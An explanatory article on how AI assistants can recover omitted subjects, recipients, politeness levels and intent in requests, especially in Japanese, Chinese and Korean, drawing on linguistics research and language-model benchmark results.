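# How AI assistants should handle requests that leave the subject, the politeness level or the intent unsaid

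## What speakers leave out and what an assistant has to supply

An underspecified request leaves out something an assistant needs to choose between materially different responses. People make such requests in every language, but the grammar of Japanese, Korean, Chinese and many other languages lets a speaker drop the subject or object when the listener should be able to infer it, so a normal request may not mention the person it concerns. An assistant that receives such a request has to infer what was left out, choose how politely to write, and decide whether to act on a guess or ask the user.

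Suppose an office worker in Osaka types this to an assistant:

明日の会議、欠席すると伝えて
*Ashita no kaigi, kesseki suru to tsutaete*
"Tell [someone] that [someone] will be absent from tomorrow's meeting."

The bracketed words are needed only in English. A Japanese reader would find the original natural and complete. It has words for tomorrow, the meeting and being absent, and a verb, *tsutaete*, that asks the assistant to pass on a message, but no word for the person who will be absent or the person who should be told.

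The absentee is probably the user, but managers also report absences for team members, and executive assistants routinely pass on messages for their bosses. If the assistant writes "I will be absent" when the absentee is Ms Tanaka, the organiser crosses the wrong name off the list. The recipient could be the organiser, the user's boss, a client or the whole team, and the politeness level depends on which. Politeness level is the degree of formality or respect that Japanese makes a writer choose through verb endings and vocabulary. The wording of the request gives little indication of which level to use. *Kesseki suru* is in the plain form because it is part of reported speech, where that form is normal, and the casual ending of *tsutaete* reflects how the user talks to the assistant, not to the boss.

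It is also unclear whether "tell" means drafting a message or sending it. An assistant without access to email can only draft the message. One with access can send it, and the user cannot easily take back a message that has gone to the wrong person. "Meeting" is also less definite than the translation suggests. *Computational Modelling of Plurality and Definiteness in Chinese Noun Phrases*, a 2024 paper on Mandarin, points out that a bare Chinese noun can be definite or indefinite, singular or plural. The same is true of the Japanese *kaigi*, so a user with two meetings tomorrow may mean both.

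*Converting the Point of View of Messages Spoken to Virtual Assistants* (2020) deals with a similar task in English. When Joe says "Tell Bob I am running late", the voice assistant should tell Bob "Joe says he is running late". The system has to turn "I" into "he", and its designers assume that it already knows the sender's and recipient's names. The Japanese request has no "I" to convert and doesn't name a recipient.

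### Zero pronouns and pro-drop languages

Linguists use the term zero pronoun for a subject or object that the speaker means but does not express, and they usually write it as Ø. The person or thing it stands for is its referent. *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (Li, Chen and He, 2026) gives the example of the Chinese question "Did you see Bill today?" A speaker can answer in full, 我看见他了 ("I saw him"), or drop the subject, the object or both. Dropping both gives Ø看见Ø了, which word for word is little more than "saw". All four answers are good Chinese and mean the same thing.

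In a pro-drop (short for "pronoun-dropping") language, speakers may leave out subjects, and in some cases objects, when context supplies them. Dryer's *Expression of Pronominal Subjects*, written for a world atlas of language structures, sorts 711 languages by how they express a subject such as "I" or "they". Only 82, including English, normally require a separate pronoun in subject position. Another 437 express the subject with an affix on the verb. In 61 others, the pronoun is the only expression of the subject, but speakers often leave it out. Most of these 61 languages are in East and Southeast Asia or in Australia.

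It matters a great deal to an assistant whether an affix marks a dropped subject or nothing does. A Spanish speaker making the same request might write *Dile que faltaré a la reunión de mañana*. The sentence has no word for "I", but the ending of *faltaré* shows that it means "I will be absent", whereas *faltará* would mean "he or she will be absent". Italian makes the same distinction with *mancherò* and *mancherà*. Dropping the pronoun here loses almost no information, though some Spanish tenses use one form for both "I" and "he or she". The *-le* in *dile*, "tell him or her", also marks the recipient.

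Japanese, Chinese and Korean verbs do not mark the person of the subject, though politeness forms in Japanese and Korean sometimes narrow it down. Dryer's Japanese example, *tegami o yonda*, "read the letter", can mean that I, we, he, she or they read it. *A Survey on Zero Pronoun Translation* (2023) uses the term "topic pro-drop" for languages in which the listener infers the referent from earlier discourse, the situation or shared knowledge. A Korean speaker who is asked "Do you need this?" can answer with the single word 필요해, "need", but someone who walked in afterwards would not know who needed what.

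### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

Philosophers of language distinguish ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification, though people tend to call all three ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives examples of each. "Bat" is ambiguous because it has two separate meanings, an animal and a piece of sports equipment. "Bald" is vague because it has one meaning with no sharp boundary, so some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. If a woman with three sisters says she will visit "one of my sisters", her words are underspecified, because their meaning is clear but they don't settle which sister she will visit.

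Like the example of the sisters, the request about the meeting leaves information out. An ambiguous word usually has only a few meanings, so an assistant can consider each one. But the person absent from the meeting in Osaka could be anyone in the user's address book, which the assistant may never have seen.

Some gaps of this kind are harmless. In the encyclopedia's example, a customer orders filet mignon without saying whether it should be cooked or raw. A customer at a restaurant expects it cooked and one at a butcher's wants it raw, so neither customer has any reason to be more specific. This is why the definition of an underspecified request includes the words "materially different". A missing detail counts only if the assistant does not already know it and would act differently depending on what it was.

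AI researchers distinguish ambiguity from underspecification less strictly. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) defines a question as ambiguous if it has distinct interpretations that lead to different answers, which includes most underspecified requests. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) instead uses underspecification as the umbrella term, covering any question that needs further context to have a single interpretation. It sorts these questions into four types. The first lacks a necessary component ("what's the capital?"). The second contains a word or name with several possible referents, such as "the Giants", which could be a football team or a baseball team. The third leaves the perspective or level of detail open, and the fourth leaves the standard open, as when a user asks for the "best" smartwatches.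 The meeting request belongs mainly to the first type.

All of those examples are in English, so pro-drop grammar is not the only source of the problem. When Huang and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on four standard sets of test questions, it labelled between 16% and 53% of the questions as underspecified. Those percentages are rough, because the classifier agreed with existing labels only about three-quarters of the time.

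### How much goes missing

*To Drop or Not to Drop?* (Ishizuki, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) reports that writers omitted 37.5% of 17,481 arguments in a corpus of written Japanese. An argument is a noun phrase that belongs to a verb, such as its subject or object. Writers omitted 46.2% of nominative arguments (roughly, subjects), 22.7% of accusative ones (direct objects) and 27.6% of dative ones, which include the person someone gives or tells something to. The meeting request omits a nominative and a dative.

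The best-known figure for Chinese comes from *Translating Pro-Drop Languages with Reconstruction Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2018), which compared the English and Chinese sides of a large collection of film and television subtitles. The English side had 2.26 million pronouns and the Chinese side 1.66 million, or about 26% fewer. In newswire the gap was only 7%. These percentages compare totals and don't count individual omissions, and some of the extra English pronouns must be ones like the "it" in "it is raining", which have no referent to recover. The contrast between the two genres is probably more useful than either number, because requests to an assistant resemble conversation much more than newswire.

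Omission rates are higher still in speech, at least in Korean. Lee's *A reconsideration of the omission of first and second person subjects* reports that Korean speakers leave out "I" and "you" as subjects in roughly 70 to 80% of cases. An automatic analysis of the bilingual dialogue data behind *C3* (2025), a benchmark for spoken assistants, found that subjects were omitted at a rate of 16.51% in Chinese and 2.42% in English. Levshina's *Which Languages are “Hot”, and which are “Cool”?* found that English-language bloggers from twenty countries left out the subject of 329 of 45,610 verbs, or 0.7%. In her comparison of news text across 56 corpora, Korean, Japanese and Chinese ranked highest for omission.

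These percentages are not comparable enough to rank the languages, because one study counts all arguments, another all pronouns, and another only first- and second-person subjects. The studies also draw on different kinds of text, such as film subtitles and blogs, and none of them measures what people type to an AI assistant.

The nearest thing to that is a set of Chinese texts from Baidu Zhidao, a question-and-answer website, in which three native speakers marked the dropped pronouns for *Neural Recovery Machine for Chinese Dropped Pronoun* (2016). "I" made up 31% of them, "you" another 31% and "it" 33%. Writers rarely dropped "he" or "she". In OntoNotes, a research corpus that includes a good deal of news, "I" and singular "you" together made up only 9%. So people who ask questions online mostly leave out themselves, the person they are talking to and the thing they are talking about, and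 an assistant has decent odds of guessing those. This helps with the first gap in the meeting request, where the missing person is probably the user, but not with the second, because the recipient of the message is a third party whom nobody has mentioned.

### Why most omissions need no question

Speakers usually omit what they expect the listener to recover, and they are good at judging what that is. *文章執筆支援のための項省略の可否判断予測モデル* (Kubota, Matsubayashi and Inui, 2026), a paper on software that helps writers spot bad omissions, gives two Japanese examples. In the first, Taro gets some black tea from a friend. In the next sentence, he goes home and drinks it with his family. The writer can leave the tea out of the second sentence, and readers will still know what the family drank. The other example is a sinister letter announcing that its sender will come tonight to take the jewel. If the letter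 left out the jewel, the reader would naturally ask what the sender was coming to take.

Ishizuki and colleagues tested how widely people share this sense. They showed five native speakers 2,373 arguments in context, always with the argument written out, and asked them a series of questions, starting with whether a reader could still identify the referent if the argument were omitted. The speakers did not know what the original author had done, but their combined judgment on whether to omit the argument matched the author's choice 97% of the time. *Quantifying Discourse Support for Omitted Pronouns* (2022) found a similar pattern in a Chinese story, where the subjects the narrator omitted tended to be characters whose earlier actions made them the obvious candidate for the current verb.

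Some zero pronouns have no particular referent to recover. Li and colleagues cite the Chinese instruction 进入房间前要脱鞋, "before entering the room, Ø must take off shoes", where Ø means people in general. An assistant that asked about every gap would be very annoying. It would respond to "Ø saw Ø" by asking "Who saw whom?" even when the user had just asked about Bill.

All of this depends on the listener having the context the speaker assumes. The readers in the Japanese experiment had on average almost 3,000 characters of preceding text to go on. A colleague at the next desk knows who runs tomorrow's meeting and whether Ms Tanaka has been coughing all week. An assistant at the start of a new conversation has only one line. The user may be leaving things out from a habit that works well with colleagues, but the assistant lacks the context that colleagues use to fill them in.

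Users find out after seeing an answer that they left out too much. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, an assistant that searches the literature and writes long reports. They kept the 203 conversations in which a user had reworded the first query after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final query contained information that the first had lacked, most often about the scope of the question. This shows that when users rephrase, they are mostly filling gaps and not just polishing the wording. The figure doesn't measure how often requests in general fall short, because the selection excluded every query that went well the first time.

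### Five possible responses

Once an assistant has recovered what it can, some gaps may remain. It then has five ways to respond.

| Response | What the assistant does with the meeting request |
|---|---|
| Silent guess | Writes "I will be absent from tomorrow's meeting" to the user's boss, with no mention that it chose the absentee or the recipient |
| Stated assumption | Writes the same message and adds: "I took this to be your own absence and addressed it to your boss. Is that right?" |
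| Several readings | Offers one draft for the user's own absence and one for a colleague's, and labels each |
| Wording that leaves the gap open | Writes 明日の会議について、欠席のご連絡です, "This is to give notice of an absence from tomorrow's meeting" |
| Clarifying question | Writes nothing yet and asks: "Who will be absent, and whom should I tell?" |

Researchers classify responses to incomplete or ambiguous requests in different ways. Wen and colleagues use three categories: Unaware, for an agent that answers with no sign of having noticed the gap; Assume, for one that states its assumptions and proceeds; and Ask. Unaware corresponds to a silent guess, although an outside observer cannot always tell whether the assistant missed the gap or noticed it and did not mention it. Saparina and Lapata compare four responses: silently committing to one interpretation, asking a clarifying question, giving a long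 answer that blends several interpretations, and listing each interpretation with its own answer, which is the format they prefer. In one of their examples, a user asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and no single database query can cover both interpretations. Stating assumptions and listing several interpretations are both forms of hedging, since each shows the user that the assistant was unsure.

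Neither scheme has a category for wording that leaves the gap open, perhaps because this is harder to do in English. In Japanese, the reply can omit whatever the request omitted and leave the recipient, who may well know more than the assistant, to fill it in. Leaving out who is absent is risky, because a notice sent from the user's own account will seem to be about the user. The name at the top of the message can be left out quite safely, since the user can add it in two seconds.

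Writing a draft for every possible reading of a request quickly becomes impractical. A message about an absence, with two possible absentees, three possible recipients and two politeness levels, would already need twelve drafts. Saparina and Lapata expect at most five interpretations per request and suggest that a clarifying question may suit requests with more. But an assistant does not have to treat every gap in a request the same way. It can silently take "tomorrow" to mean tomorrow in Osaka, state that it assumed the user was the absentee, and ask only who should get the message.

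## Recovering who or what is meant

The meeting request from Osaka leaves an assistant with two people to identify, the absentee and the recipient. Fluent readers do this without noticing, but it takes several steps, and Li and colleagues tested language models on each one separately. The reader has to notice that something is missing, decide whether the gap refers to a particular person or thing, decide whether that person or thing appears in the text or only in the situation, and then identify it. A mistake at an early step can undermine the later ones, since an assistant that doesn't notice the recipient is missing won't try to identify them.

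### From the gap to the referent

Nothing on the page marks a zero pronoun. Walker, Iida and Cote point out in *Japanese Discourse and the Process of Centering* that Japanese verbs agree with neither subject nor object, so a reader can detect a gap only by knowing what each verb requires. The verb *au*, "meet", requires two parties, so *Tarō ga aimashita*, "Taro met", has a gap and sounds wrong unless the listener already has some idea whom he met. The sentence also omits the time and place, but those are optional, so nobody needs to fill them in.

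The same check works on the meeting request. *Tsutaeru*, "tell", requires a teller, a hearer and a message. The assistant is the teller and the request includes the message, so only the hearer is missing. *Kesseki suru*, "be absent", requires someone who is absent, and the request doesn't specify who that is.

Some gaps stand for nobody in particular, as in the instruction Ø进入房间前要脱鞋 ("Ø must take off shoes before entering the room"). In Ø要走了 ("Ø am leaving"), Ø is the speaker. The two sentences look rather alike because both begin with a gap and contain 要, which means "must" in the first and "be about to" in the second.

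The missing subject of Ø要走了 is the speaker, who is part of the situation but isn't mentioned in the text. Linguists call this deictic reference. Anaphoric reference is to something the text has already mentioned, and cataphoric reference is to something it is about to mention. How often each type occurs depends heavily on the kind of text. In Li and colleagues' data, 224 of the 339 referential zero pronouns in telephone conversations were deictic, compared with none of the 87 in newswire. Deictic zero pronouns are probably common in requests to an assistant too.

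For a robot, the situation includes whatever is in view. *Disambiguating Reference in Visually Grounded Dialogues* (Inadumi, Ueda and Yoshino, 2025) uses recordings of people working with an assistive robot in Japanese. In one exchange about a cup, the Japanese omits both the subject and the object of "take", but a listener who can see the cup can still understand it. The researchers trained a model to work out which phrases in a dialogue refer to the same thing, and then to match phrases to objects in the video. Training on the first task helped mainly with pronouns, which carry little information themselves. The model's top choice was right for 36% of pronouns, up from 28%, while the figure for ordinary nouns stayed at 34%.

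A typed request comes with less context, limited to the user, the assistant, the date, and any calendar, address book or file the assistant can open. This is enough to suggest that the user is the absentee, but it may not be enough to identify the recipient unless the calendar entry names an organiser.

### Clues in Japanese grammar

Japanese verbs don't mark person, but other parts of the grammar narrow down who is meant. The particle *wa* marks the topic, roughly what the sentence is about, while *ga* marks a subject without making it the topic. Walker and colleagues asked native speakers to interpret short invented stories that differed in one such detail. In one story, Taro hits Jiro in front of everybody, and then one of them completely ignores the other all day, with both names left out of the second sentence. When *ga* marked Taro in the first sentence, most readers with a clear preference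 thought Jiro did the ignoring, and only three chose Taro. When *wa* marked him, 10 out of 14 chose Taro. The groups were too small for a statistical test, but changing the particle seems to have reversed who most readers thought did the ignoring.

Verbs of giving are a stronger clue. Japanese has more than one verb for "give", and the choice depends on whose side the speaker takes. *Kureru* sides with the receiver, *ageru* (or the blunter *yaru*) with the giver. Speakers also attach these verbs to other verbs to present an action as a favour:

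手伝ってくれた
*Tetsudatte kureta*
"Ø helped Ø", normally "someone helped me"

手伝ってあげた
*Tetsudatte ageta*
"Ø helped Ø", normally "I helped someone"

Neither sentence has a pronoun, but the helper and the person helped have changed places. The "me" in the first can also mean someone close to the speaker, such as a relative. If a user writes 田中さんが手伝ってくれたので、お礼のメールを書いて ("Ms Tanaka helped Ø, so write a thank-you email"), the assistant can fairly safely write the email in the user's name.

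Walker and colleagues measured how much *kureru* affects whom readers take to be the unstated subject. In their story, Taro is entering data into a computer and Jiro shows him some old data. The next sentence describes someone explaining several differences but leaves out who explains them and to whom. With a plain verb, 22 readers thought Jiro did the explaining and 12 thought Taro did. With *kureru* attached to the same verb, 33 thought it was Jiro and 1 thought it was Taro. The rest of the story was the same, so common sense about who explains data to whom cannot account for the difference.

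Japanese speakers use respectful (honorific) verb forms for other people's actions but not their own, so these forms rule out the speaker as the subject. If the office worker had written 欠席される (*kesseki sareru*), a respectful form of "be absent", the absentee would almost certainly have been someone else, probably a boss or a client. Braun (2026) notes in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* that the right honorific form depends on who the verb refers to as well as on who is listening. Readers normally use honorifics to resolve ambiguities, so Walker and colleagues left them out of their stories to isolate the other clues. The plain form in the actual request is weaker evidence of who is absent, since a user could also write it about a colleague.

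Chinese offers far less help of this kind. It has no equivalent of *wa*. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on Chinese Zero Anaphora* (2025), readers have to rely instead on what the passage has been about, what the words mean and what they know about the world.

### Centering theory

Even in Japanese, when a sentence leaves a person unmentioned, the grammar often fits several candidates. Centering theory describes how one sentence makes some of these candidates more likely than others in the next. Grosz, Joshi and Weinstein developed it in the 1980s, and Walker and colleagues adapted it to Japanese.

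For each sentence, the theory lists the people and things the sentence mentions and ranks them by prominence. Walker and colleagues use this order for Japanese:

topic > person whose side the speaker takes > subject > indirect object > direct object > others

The person whom a verb like *kureru* favours ranks second. The item at the top of the list is the preferred center, a prediction of what the next sentence will be about. The backward-looking center, or just "center" below, is what a sentence is actually about. It is the highest-ranked item on the previous sentence's list that the current sentence mentions, and a zero pronoun counts as a mention. If the sentence uses a zero pronoun for anything on that list, it must use one for the center too.

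There are four ways to get from one sentence to the next, depending on whether the center stays the same and whether it is at the top of the new list. The numbers give the order in which readers should prefer them.

| | Same center as the previous sentence | New center |
|---|---|---|
| Center is at the top of the new list | Continue (1) | Smooth shift (3) |
| Center is lower on the new list | Retain (2) | Rough shift (4) |

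Here is one of Walker and colleagues' examples:

太郎は花子を映画に誘いました。
*Tarō wa Hanako o eiga ni sasoimashita.*
"Taro invited Hanako to the movies."

Ø一日中何も手につきませんでした。
*Ø ichinichijū nani mo te ni tsukimasen deshita.*
"Ø couldn't get anything done all day."

Common sense allows either reading. Taro may have been waiting nervously for an answer, or the invitation may have flustered Hanako. But *wa* makes Taro the center of the first sentence, whose list has Taro first and Hanako second. If Ø is Taro, he remains the center in the second sentence. He is also at the top of its list because he is the only person in it, so the transition is a Continue. If Ø is Hanako, she is the only item carried over, so she becomes the new center and the transition is a smooth shift. Continue ranks higher, so readers should choose Taro.

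The prediction matched how most readers understood a slightly longer story. Taro buys a new computer, Ø shows it to John, and Ø explains the new functions to Ø. Of 28 readers, 27 thought Taro was the one explaining.

Under the theory, readers should disagree about some stories. In one, Hanako finishes an exam, goes back to the classroom and puts her books in her locker. Then Michiko explains to Ø how to solve the problems, and Ø invites Ø to lunch. Hanako is still the center when Michiko explains things to her, but she is now the indirect object and Michiko is the subject. Readers who keep treating Hanako as the topic will think she does the inviting, while those who think the story is turning to Michiko will think Michiko does. Readers chose Hanako by 28 to 6 when *ga* marked Michiko, but split 18 to 16 when *wa* marked her.

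*Centering in Japanese Discourse* (1990), an earlier paper by the same researchers, called this "topic ambiguity" and argued that *wa* on the newcomer would rule it out. Their survey found nearly the reverse, since *wa* turned a clear preference into a roughly even split. The later version of the theory treats this result as a conflict between two defaults. The same ambiguity can arise when an assistant summarises meeting notes or a chat log. If it confidently names one person in a sentence like this, about half of its readers will think it has the wrong one.

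This evidence comes from about 35 volunteers, mostly bilingual engineers recruited through internet newsgroups, and the stories are artificial. Walker and colleagues also describe a pattern their theory gets wrong. After "Taro likes Hanako", the sentence *Jirō wa kirai da* can easily mean "Jiro dislikes her", although the theory ranks that reading low. The listener seems to carry over the whole frame "X likes Y", not just a person.

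Centering also needs a previous sentence, but the meeting request is the first line of a conversation, so there is no list to consult. If the user had begun with 田中さんは熱があります ("Ms Tanaka has a fever"), Ms Tanaka would have been the center, and the request would naturally have been read as meaning that she would miss the meeting.

### How well models find and fill the gaps

Li and colleagues took a random tenth of the Chinese documents in OntoNotes, where linguists have annotated the omissions. The sample had 172 documents with 3,607 zero pronouns, from sources including newswire and phone calls. They tested seven models, all from 2025: three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek's V3.2, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI o4-mini.

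The scores below are percentages. The first three columns and "grouping" use F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. The other columns give accuracy.

| Model | Notice the gap | Anyone in particular? | Text or situation? | Identify: multiple choice | Identify: open question | Identify: grouping | Translate | Translate, gaps marked |
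|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.2 | 40.0 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 25.3 | 22.6 | 35.3 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.3 | 35.6 | 28.4 | 22.1 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.4 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 24.5 | 28.3 | 21.5 | 39.8 | 59.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.2 | 38.3 | 42.4 | 22.4 | 26.5 | 37.7 | 43.6 | 65.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6 | 39.9 | 43.1 | 21.8 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 35.6 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.4 | 41.9 | 39.5 | 21.0 | 31.6 | 4.7 | 38.5 | 63.0 |
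| o4-mini | 30.4 | 58.6 | 45.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 | 26.5 | 38.1 | 77.8 |

The smallest model found only 2% of the gaps. R1 found 43%, and a third of the places it marked were real gaps. On one example, its reasoning was much like the procedure above for *au* and *tsutaeru*. It split the text into clauses and checked whether each verb had everything it needed. R1 did far better on blogs (63) and phone calls (57) than on newswire (19), which is encouraging for assistants. The task is also hard for people, including trained linguists. Li and colleagues did not test people on the same items, so nobody knows how far R1's score of 38 is below human performance.

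Every model except o4-mini classified almost every gap as referring to someone in particular. Their F1 on gaps that referred to nobody was between 0 and 13, against 45 for o4-mini. An assistant that did the same would try to work out which particular person must take off their shoes. The labels may make the problem look worse than it is, because Li and colleagues counted a gap as referring to someone only if the corpus linked it to another mention of the same person or thing. A speaker who is left out once and never referred to again would therefore seem to count as nobody.

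When a gap did refer to something, the larger models were good at recognising that the referent came earlier in the text, scoring 75 to 86. No model scored above 46 on gaps whose referent lay in the situation, which include the unexpressed "I" and "you" common in requests.

The researchers then marked a gap and asked the models what it referred to, in three formats. Scores were mostly between 20% and 30%, and multiple choice produced the worst results even though it lists the answers. People on the phone rarely use each other's full names, so the correct option was often just another pronoun or gap. The many wrong options included a lot of names and nouns, and the models chose the names. On phone calls, they scored 4% to 6% in this format, compared with 22% to 37% when they could answer in their own words.

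In a similar error example from the paper, an article describes how a jockey called Cyrus overeats and then vomits to keep his weight down. He says that if Ø takes a walk round the jockeys' changing room, "you" will see how common this is. Ø is clearly "you", but both models tested chose "Cyrus" from a list of options. A reader who always preferred a Continue and didn't notice that Cyrus had started talking to someone else would give the same answer.

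Two bilingual annotators checked the models' English translations of 269 zero pronouns. The models got 35% to 44% right, with little difference between large and small models. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Japanese–English translation, describes how such errors appear to a reader, as pronouns of the wrong gender or people who have swapped roles. In one of the phone calls Li and colleagues used, a speaker is apparently describing a small boy who misses his uncle and has become very talkative. R1 translated this as "I was just thinking of Uncle. I've become quite talkative lately".

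When the researchers marked the gaps in the Chinese text, R1 correctly wrote that *he* missed his uncle and *he* loved to talk, and its overall accuracy rose from 36% to 79%. Without the marks, a warning that the text contained omissions and needed care raised R1's accuracy to 55%, but it did not help the two smallest models. Across the seven models, skill at noticing gaps had a 0.96 correlation with translation accuracy after such a warning. Seven models is a small sample, but both results suggest that the main weakness is in noticing the gaps. They also suggest that developers can improve a reasoning model's results by instructing it to look for missing subjects and objects before it acts on a request.

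R1's 79% in translation is harder to reconcile with its 32% on the open questions, because the gap in the sentence was marked in both tests. Translation is probably the easier test. A translator who writes "he" gets credit even if they couldn't have named the man, while the open question requires the right phrase from the document. It is also possible to translate a sentence without settling who is meant. In a Japanese technical report on GPT-4o, Nozue, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2025) found that the model often produced natural English even when it could not identify the missing subject or object. So 79% is too high an estimate of how often R1 knew who was meant, and 32% is probably too low.

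Nobody seems to have published comparable scores for the models people use in late 2026. Li and colleagues left out the strongest reasoning models of their time because of the cost, and models have improved a lot on other tasks since then. The study's figures are therefore a better guide to which steps are hard than to how often a current assistant will fail.

### Choosing between two candidates

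Most omissions in a corpus like OntoNotes have one obvious referent, so the hard part is noticing them. Other tests, such as Winograd schemas, make the referent itself hard to choose. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes whom a pronoun refers to. In the classic example, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it.

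For *Evaluating Large Language Models on Chinese Zero Anaphora*, researchers at Fudan University deleted the pronouns from a Chinese set of these schemas, so that the sentence reads "because Ø feared violence". They discarded 44 of the 284 sentences because Chinese grammar doesn't allow the pronoun to be dropped there. Five native speakers agreed closely on the remaining 240 (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4, ChatGLM-4 and LLaMA-3, all now old models, could tell who or what was meant when nearby words made it clear, but all three misread the same 19 sentences (8% of the set). This suggests that asking a second model to check the first would not catch every error.

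Reese and Smirnova (2025), in *Linguistic Proficiency of Humans and LLMs in Japanese*, compared GPT-4o with 23 native speakers on Japanese schemas. A typical pair begins with Tony helping Jeff and continues either "he wanted to help" or "he needed help". People chose the right referent 92% of the time on ten well-formed sentences, and GPT-4o 78%. Both did poorly (63% and 61%) on ten sentences with faulty grammar, mostly from bad translation from English. GPT-4o scored 97% and people 92% on ten sentences that mentioned American culture, such as the robots in the *Transformers* films, so knowing the subject evidently matters as much as knowing the language.

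With five pairs per category, one awkward pair could shift these numbers a lot. The sentences also use explicit pronouns, *kare* ("he") and *kanojo* ("she"), which Walker and colleagues describe as rare in normal Japanese speech. A Japanese speaker would usually omit them, so the study tests whether the model can choose between Tony and Jeff, but not whether it would detect the need to choose if the pronoun were missing.

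Braun's benchmark, J-PragEval, has 56 items on implicit subjects, each with two versions of a short scenario and two possible continuations. Braun ran it on TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model. The model chose the correct continuation 61% of the time with one version of the scenario and 46% with the other, which is not far from guessing. Yet its choice changed between versions on 77% of items, so the scenario clearly influenced the choice, but not reliably in the right direction.

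Braun also trained a simple classifier to read the contrast from the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. It scored 48%, where chance is 50%, and Braun concludes that the model works out the subject while writing its answer. That may be true, but the failure of a simple classifier on 56 examples is weak evidence for it. Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. For the honorific items, the reported accuracies of 55% and 34% mean the preference can switch on at most 89% of items, but the paper reports 93%. Braun wrote the items, and the recorded agreement on the right answer was only 0.6 for a handful of those about implicit subjects.

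## Working out what an indirect request asks for

The office worker in Osaka left out two people, but the verb *tsutaete* at least made it clear that the message was a request. The same worker could have typed this instead:

明日の会議、出られなくなりました
*Ashita no kaigi, derarenaku narimashita*
"Ø can no longer attend tomorrow's meeting."

An indirect request asks for something without having the form of a request. The stock example in English is "It's cold in here", which Ruytenbeek's *Indirect Speech Acts* contrasts with the direct "Close the window". "I can't make Thursday's meeting" is also grammatically a statement. A user who tells an assistant this presumably wants it to act, but that could mean writing to the organiser, finding a new date or just deleting the calendar entry.

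### From what is said to what is wanted

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how listeners get from one to the other. He assumed that people in a conversation normally cooperate, and he described what this involves in four groups of maxims:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
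- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

Sometimes a remark would break a maxim unless the speaker meant or believed something more. The listener can then infer the extra meaning, which Grice called an implicature. In one of his examples, a man beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the man can infer that it is probably open.

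Suppose a visitor says "It's cold in here" to a host who is sitting by an open window. Following Grice's general pattern, the host could reason like this:

1. The visitor has said that the room is cold.
2. I can feel that already, so the remark tells me almost nothing.
3. The visitor doesn't seem to have stopped cooperating, so the remark must have some other point.
4. It would have one if the visitor wanted a warmer room and thought I could help.
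5. The visitor knows I can work this out and has done nothing to stop me, such as adding "but I like it that way".
6. So the visitor is implying that they would like me to make the room warmer.

The conclusion doesn't specify closing the window. The host could do that, turn up the heating or fetch a blanket, and the visitor may not have had any of these in mind. Grice pointed out that several explanations may make a remark cooperative, and that when the list is open, the implicature is indeterminate too.

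Grice's pattern shows that the remark needs a point, but a complaint would have a point too. Searle, in *Indirect Speech Acts* (1975, reprinted in 1979), explains how it can be a request. On his account, the speaker performs two acts at once and makes the request by making the statement. What links them is a set of conditions that any request has to meet:

- **Preparatory:** the hearer is able to do the thing.
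- **Sincerity:** the speaker wants the hearer to do it.
- **Propositional content:** the speaker is talking about something the hearer will do in the future.
- **Essential:** the utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do it.

Speakers can make a request indirectly by bringing up one of the first three conditions. For example, they can ask about the hearer's ability ("Can you pass the salt?") or state their own wish ("I want you to do it"). They can also give a reason for the action ("It's cold in here").

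The preparatory condition is particularly useful to an assistant because it rules out whatever the assistant can't do. A home assistant that controls the heating but not the windows can take "It's cold in here" as a request to turn up the heating. If a chatbot controls neither, the user is more likely to be making small talk or asking for advice. Similarly, if an assistant can draft text but can't open the calendar, the user who can no longer attend the meeting probably wants a draft.

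A missing subject can make the intent harder to work out. A Japanese speaker may say only 寒い (*samui*, "cold"), without specifying whether the room is cold or they feel cold. If the room is warm but the speaker feels cold, they may be ill, and turning up the heating wouldn't address the cause.

The wording of some indirect requests shows that they are requests for action. Ruytenbeek cites the linguist Jerrold Sadock's observation that "please" doesn't go with a genuine request for information, so "Can you please close the window?" can only be a request for action. "It's cold in here" contains no such clue, so the listener has to rely entirely on the situation.

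### How directly people ask

The best-known comparison of requests across languages is *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics* (1989), by Blum-Kulka, House and Kasper. The researchers gave students written dialogues with a line missing and asked them to fill it in. They then sorted the requests into nine levels of directness, from the most direct to the least:

| Group | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Imperative | Close the window. |
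| Direct | Naming the request | I'm asking you to close the window. |
| Direct | Naming it, but softened | I'd like to ask you to close the window. |
| Direct | Obligation | You'll have to close the window. |
| Direct | Wish | I want you to close the window. |
| Conventionally indirect | Suggestion | How about closing the window? |
| Conventionally indirect | Question about a condition for the request | Could you close the window? |
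| Hint | Strong hint | The window has been open all morning. |
| Hint | Mild hint | It's cold in here. |

"I want you to…" is direct on this scale but indirect by Searle's definition, so measurements of how indirectly a group speaks depend partly on which definition the researcher used.

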